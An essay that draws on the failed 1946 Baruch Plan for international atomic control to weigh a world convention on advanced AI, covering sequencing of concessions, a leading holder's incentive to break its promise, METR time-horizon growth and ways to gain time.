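In January 1946 the UN General Assembly's first resolution created a commission on atomic energy. That month, according to the Arms Control Association's *Going for Baruch*, the US secretary of state asked his deputy, Dean Acheson, to chair a committee on the subject. A board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, did most of the committee's work. The board's leading scientist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb.

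The consultants decided that inspection alone would fail. Making fuel for a power station and making material for a bomb begin with the same steps, so an inspector in a nationally owned plant would have to guess what its owners intended. They proposed that an Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium and thorium and run every dangerous plant itself, while countries could do safer work under licence. Any dangerous plant that the Authority did not run would be illegal, regardless of its stated purpose.

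The Authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country could gain much by seizing the plants on its own soil. Wu's *The Baruch Plan* (1972), a study for the US Congress, reports that the consultants expected a country that seized a plant to need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat. During that year, the other countries could go to war against it with conventional weapons.

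The rule about ownership would suit AI quite well. If only a world body could lawfully run clusters above a certain size, finding one run by anyone else would prove a violation, and nobody would have to work out what it was computing. But there would be no year of warning, because a government that seized a cluster with a trained model already on it could use the model the same day.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom the Senate trusted, to present the plan. Baruch changed it to return most mining and refining to private industry, and added punishments. In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said the Authority should also lead the world in atomic research, because otherwise it might not recognise misuse. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

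Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups had unanimously opposed the punishments as unworkable. They saw their plan as a warning system and thought complete security was impossible. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of what the episode could teach about AI, adds that the veto was probably worthless in practice. The only real punishment for a great power was war, and other countries could threaten that without the Council's permission. But the veto mattered a great deal to Moscow, because most UN members usually sided with the United States.

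Andrei Gromyko gave the Soviet reply five days later. He proposed that governments first sign a ban on atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each country would punish its own violators, and a committee would study how to check compliance. The veto would stay. The Americans would have had to destroy their bombs before anyone had agreed on a system of inspection.

The commission adopted a report based on Baruch's proposals on 30 December 1946, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), reporting for the *New York Herald Tribune*, was too hopeful in calling this a triumph for the American plan and the veto "the only major item of divergence". Gromyko had accepted that inspectors could take some decisions by majority vote, but nobody had agreed when the United States would give up its bombs. The Security Council sent the question back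 to the commission in March 1947, and the commission admitted a stalemate in May 1948. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and the talks stopped that November.

According to *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a forum post about AI, the UN dissolved the commission in 1952, and the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957. The agency inspects plants that others run, the arrangement that Lilienthal's consultants had rejected.

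### Who gives up what first

Both governments said they wanted a world without atomic weapons, but each wanted the other to take the first real risk. Under the American plan, the Authority would first survey the world's uranium and thorium, then take over the plants, and take over the bombs last, on a date that neither the consultants nor Baruch would name. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained in July 1946 that the Soviet Union had only "two cards" to play, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium deposits. He objected that it would have to reveal both at once, and that the Americans would then decide whether to continue.

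Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because the United States could have left after the survey, having learned Soviet secrets and given up very little. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* stated openly that the existing plants would remain on American soil throughout the transition, so the country would be "in a favorable position" if the plan broke down. The consultants had not wanted to write about stages at all, because doing so implied distrust of the Russians. But General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, insisted that Americans should know where they would stand if someone "suddenly doublecrossed them".

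The Soviet order of steps had the opposite fault, because it required the United States to give up its bombs before controls were in place. Truman wrote to Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm. It had sent most of its soldiers home after the war, while the Soviet Union had kept a large army, so the Americans relied on the bomb to make up the difference.

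Dividing the exchange into small steps can reduce the risk. Suppose a working agreement is worth 50 to each side, and a side that quits right after the other's concession keeps the value of that concession. If each concession is worth 10, a side that quits gains 10 and loses 50, so the exchange should hold. A single concession worth 100 is unsafe wherever it comes in the order. The Americans could have given up their bombs a few at a time, but the Soviet Union had no bombs to give up in return. Its secrets were also hard to divide, and it could not take back the location of a uranium mine once the Americans knew it. Zaidi and Dafoe think that two equally armed powers might have found a fair bargain more easily.

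They also describe a difficulty that no sequence would have removed. Inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them exactly what to bomb. They judge that any one of several obstacles would have been enough to defeat the plan. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb, and by mid-1946 the American government was negotiating mainly for propaganda. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable. The plan's failure therefore doesn't prove that a better sequence would fail elsewhere, but even a government that had offered to give up its monopoly wanted to do so as the last step.

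Model weights would make the sequence harder to arrange. A country that hands over a plutonium factory no longer has it, but a company that hands over its weights can keep a copy on a few hard drives, and nobody can prove that it has deleted the last one. Chips are more like factories because they are bulky, use a lot of electricity and wear out, so whoever controls the supply keeps some control over future computing. A practical exchange would probably start with chips. The United States and China could, for example, each put a tenth of their largest clusters under joint guard every few months. Each would keep running its best models on the remaining clusters until near the end. Hiding the last tenth would be the most dangerous, as hiding the last bombs would have been under Clark and Sohn's plan.

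Zaidi and Dafoe list other differences between AI and the bomb, most of which make AI harder to control. Companies own the technology, it is already useful throughout the economy, and its use is harder to verify than a nuclear test. AI has also had no equivalent of Hiroshima, which had shown everyone by 1946 what the bomb could do. But they judged in 2021 that the great powers knew more about one another than in Stalin's time and that their interests were less opposed.

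### The holder's promise

Suppose the convention finishes its work, and the state or company with the most advanced AI has promised to accept the result. When the day of the handover comes, it can still refuse. Let *p* be the chance that others would punish a refusal effectively, *L* the loss that the punishment would cause, and *G* the gain from keeping control. A holder that cares only about its own interests will hand over only if

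*pL* > *G*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *L* is 100 and *G* is 30, so the holder should keep its promise if *p* is above 30 per cent. Early on, other countries can withhold chipmaking equipment, steal the weights, sabotage data centres or threaten war. If that makes *p* 50 per cent, refusing to hand over brings an expected loss of 50 and a gain of only 30, so the holder keeps its promise. Later, its AI may be good enough to defend its networks, replace its imports and perhaps disarm its rivals. If *p* then falls to 5 per cent, the expected loss is only 5 and the gain is still 30, so the holder does better by refusing.

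The gain would also grow, because control of a more powerful system is worth more. If *G* rose to 80, a 50 per cent chance of punishment would no longer be enough. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that more nuclear weapons add little to a country's power once it is sure it could retaliate after any attack, but they see no obvious point at which more advanced AI would stop adding to it. The promise would therefore become harder to keep as the technology grew stronger, which is when the convention would need it most.

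The United States in 1946 is a fair illustration. Nobody could punish it for keeping the bomb, and it kept the bomb.

Some holders would have other reasons to hand over control. If keeping it carried a 20 per cent chance of a disaster with a loss of 100, which a handover would prevent, the net gain from refusing would fall from 30 to 10, and a *p* of just over 10 per cent would be enough. This reason applies only if the holder believes the new body would be more careful than the holder. A president might also keep the promise because it was right, or because voters and engineers would rebel if he broke it. Their power to rebel is part of *p*, and it too would shrink as AI took over their work.

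The holder should therefore give up the means of refusing while *p* is still high. It could, for instance, install chips that stop working unless several countries renew their licence every few months. Refusing would then mean defeating the locks before the licence ran out, which is much harder than ignoring a treaty. Baruch said that a country giving up "winning weapons" needed "more than words to reassure it". The countries waiting to receive power also need more than a promise made in advance.

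### How a leading project could become a world government

*AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, describes how the first project to build AGI could end up ruling the world without having planned to. The project has to decide whose instructions the system will follow when its written rules are unclear or need changing. The obvious answer is the project's own board. If the AGI then speeds up research enough to produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, the board would control that too. The board might then be able to automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival. Other people would then have only as much power as the project chose to give them.

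This scenario depends on an intelligence explosion that is fast, long and concentrated in one place, and on developers being able to make the system obey them. Forethought claims only that nobody can rule it out. If it did happen, a constitutional convention that met afterwards would be advising a government that already existed.

Forethought argues that a company is the least likely to reach this position, because its own government can watch it and seize it by force. A company in California would face a high *p* from the US government and a very low *p* from a world assembly. If the company gave up control of its AI, it would almost certainly give it to the US government.

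A single government's project would face only foreign threats. Forethought therefore prefers a coalition of democracies, whose members could resist if one of them became authoritarian. But it acknowledges that such a coalition would also have more military power, fewer potential enemies and perhaps the whole chip supply chain. Outsiders would then be less able to force it to share anything. Forethought wants them to receive large benefits and credible assurances that the coalition will respect their sovereignty. Like any other promise to outsiders, though, those assurances would come from the stronger side.

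Its reasons for leaving out the rest of the world vary in strength. The most convincing is that the United States would not give up so much power, and that pressing it to do so might make it go ahead alone. A weaker one is that going from one ruler to a hundred million people with a say multiplies the number represented by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it only by about ten. That ratio is a poor measure of importance, since giving women the vote was a major reform even though it only doubled the electorate. The billions left out would care more about whether anyone had to listen to them.

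Forethought also suggests fixing each country's share of the votes in advance. If votes depended on population, and digital beings ever counted as people, a country could take over by creating large numbers of digital citizens.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* compares such a project with an American government project, regulated private companies and a UN-led project. The author tentatively prefers the international project but worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions and concentrated power. None of these proposals starts with a world convention. A coalition could hold one later, but that is when it could most easily refuse the result.

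### What eighteen months would cost

The inequality makes the length of the talks important. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon, the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes in half of attempts. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the horizon doubled every four months in METR's original results, and that some abilities are still growing exponentially in an update with harder tasks. In that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. Suppose the doubling time is now 3.6 months and the best models have a horizon of 27 hours when the talks begin.

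A horizon that keeps doubling at this rate grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) in *t* months. In eighteen months it doubles five times, growing by a factor of 32. The table applies the formula to conventions of different lengths, assuming nobody pauses.

| Length of talks | Example | Growth factor | A 27-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | MacAskill's proposed convention | 1.2 | 33 hours |
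| 4 months | Philadelphia, or Iceland's council | 2.2 | 58 hours |
| 12 months | Chile's first convention | 10 | 270 hours |
| 18 months | Roughly, the European convention | 32 | 860 hours |

On these assumptions, a model could do about three days' work on its own at the start of an eighteen-month convention and about five months' work by the end. Ratification would take longer still.

The factor of 32 is approximate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, though the horizons changed a good deal more. A 10 per cent change in the doubling time would put the eighteen-month factor between about 23 and 47.

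A model with a time horizon 32 times as long is not 32 times as capable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for the systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The most serious challenge concerns work outside the tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's results with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the forecast task lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's, and OpenAI's had grown much more slowly than the forecasts implied. If the length of tasks AI can usefully do doubled every 7.2 months instead of every 3.6, it would still grow about sixfold in eighteen months. That is a large change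 in what the delegates are trying to regulate, whereas the United States changed little during the four months the Philadelphia delegates took to write its rules.

### Ways to gain time

The simplest remedy is to meet before anyone has decisive AI, when *p* is higher and no government can be sure that the rules will restrain it rather than another. Elster wanted constitutions to take effect only after some years for a similar reason. Liebeskind's doubt about the steam engine also applies, because early delegates would not know what they were regulating. They could still decide who would make later decisions and how to dismiss those people, which requires much less foresight than deciding which systems will be dangerous. But the Americans already have good reason to expect the leading project to be theirs, so governments are already less uncertain about whom the rules would restrain.

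MacAskill proposes a pause during the talks, which would stop the holder's position from improving while the delegates argued. Inspection is one of the powers the convention would be meeting to create, so the governments would need at least a rough system for verifying the pause before the first session. They would also have to decide what the pause covered. If companies could keep buying chips and finding better uses for existing models, the next round of training might produce a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ended.

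AI could speed up the drafting. It can translate for every delegate at once and look for contradictions between clauses, which people can then check. It seems less reliable at the judgements that constitutions depend on. According to Newsroom America, models designed new AI tests for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model that cannot reliably tell a good philosophical argument from a bad one should probably not settle a dispute about fair representation.

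Delegates would also rely on products made by the companies they were trying to regulate. The UN commission had a similar problem in 1946, when its technical committee got most of its information from the United States. The Soviet member called the committee's conclusions "hypothetical and conditional" because he thought the information was incomplete. His objection was reasonable, but his own government was not offering any more information.

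The remaining remedy is to write temporary rules quickly and replace them later. Forethought recommends this for an AGI project, and cites Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. Intelsat's 1964 interim agreement gave the American member most of the votes. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, limited every member to 40 per cent. So a leading country can accept a smaller share of the votes than it began with. But the United States needed other countries, because an international satellite call requires a ground station at each end. A country with a decisive lead in AI might not depend on others in this way.

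If the limits on the holder expire when the members fail to agree on a replacement, the holder can escape them by waiting. If its permission to run the most powerful systems expires instead, the holder needs a new agreement to keep running them. The Chicago draft used the second method for emergency powers, which lapsed after six months unless large majorities renewed them. An AI convention should copy this rule, ideally with chips that enforce it, although the other members could then use the deadline to extract concessions unrelated to safety.

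### The case for holding one

The best argument for a convention is that nobody else has a better claim to decide. Company boards answer to shareholders. The US government answers to voters in a country with about 4 per cent of the world's people. Five governments can each veto action by the Security Council, a right they owe to the outcome of the Second World War. The General Assembly gives Tuvalu the same vote as India. A convention of delegates from most of the world's states, chosen under rules agreed beforehand, would represent the people affected better than any of these, even if unelected governments sent many of the delegates.

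People may not obey a convention just because it has a better claim than the alternatives, but a fixed date could increase *p*. The most advanced chips depend on factories in Taiwan and on equipment from the Netherlands and Japan. If only one of these countries cut off supplies to a holder that refused to hand over power, that country would suffer alone and might achieve little. If all of them had announced that they would act on the same day, each would have more reason to expect the others to follow through. Employees, opposition parties and allied governments could also organise around the date, which they could not do with a vague commitment to share power eventually.

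Setting a date in advance achieves little by itself. When the vote on reviewing the UN Charter came due in 1955, no government had prepared to impose consequences on the others for postponing, so they postponed the review.

### The case against

A convention could not itself enforce its decisions on a great power. Other states could threaten sanctions or sabotage to defend those decisions, but they could do the same for an ordinary treaty between the main AI powers, which would be much quicker to negotiate. The convention may therefore be unnecessary if those states are willing to act, and it will probably fail if they are not. This argument is strong, but it overlooks that countries may be readier to take risks for rules they helped to write, while a treaty between the United States and China would give most of them no reason to take those risks.

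One group could also capture the convention. Its organisers would choose the experts, the leading companies would know most about the technology, and the strongest government would probably arrive with a finished draft. D. V. Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation in 1946, expected any international atomic authority to be "in reality, probably… American". A Chinese adviser could raise the same objection to an AI authority whose inspectors had all trained at American companies.

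The delegates would also make mistakes. The 1946 plan relied partly on "denatured" uranium and plutonium, which countries could supposedly use in power stations but not in bombs. Experts at the time believed denaturing would work, though Baruch warned that the public had overestimated it. It later turned out to be technically impossible. Delegates today would have to trust experts on equally new questions, such as whether a test can show that an AI system is safe.

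National constitutions survive such mistakes because people can amend them or, if that fails, disobey. Officials resign, soldiers refuse to fire and taxpayers stop paying. A world authority with custody of the most advanced AI might not need officials, soldiers or taxpayers. The inequality would then apply to the authority too, because nobody could penalize it for refusing to obey. The first objection to a convention is that it would be too weak to make the holder obey. If the delegates solved that by giving their standing body enough power, they might create a holder much harder to remove than the original one. The safest design would therefore leave each of the four powers with a different body, and keep the chips in several countries that could each switch off their own.
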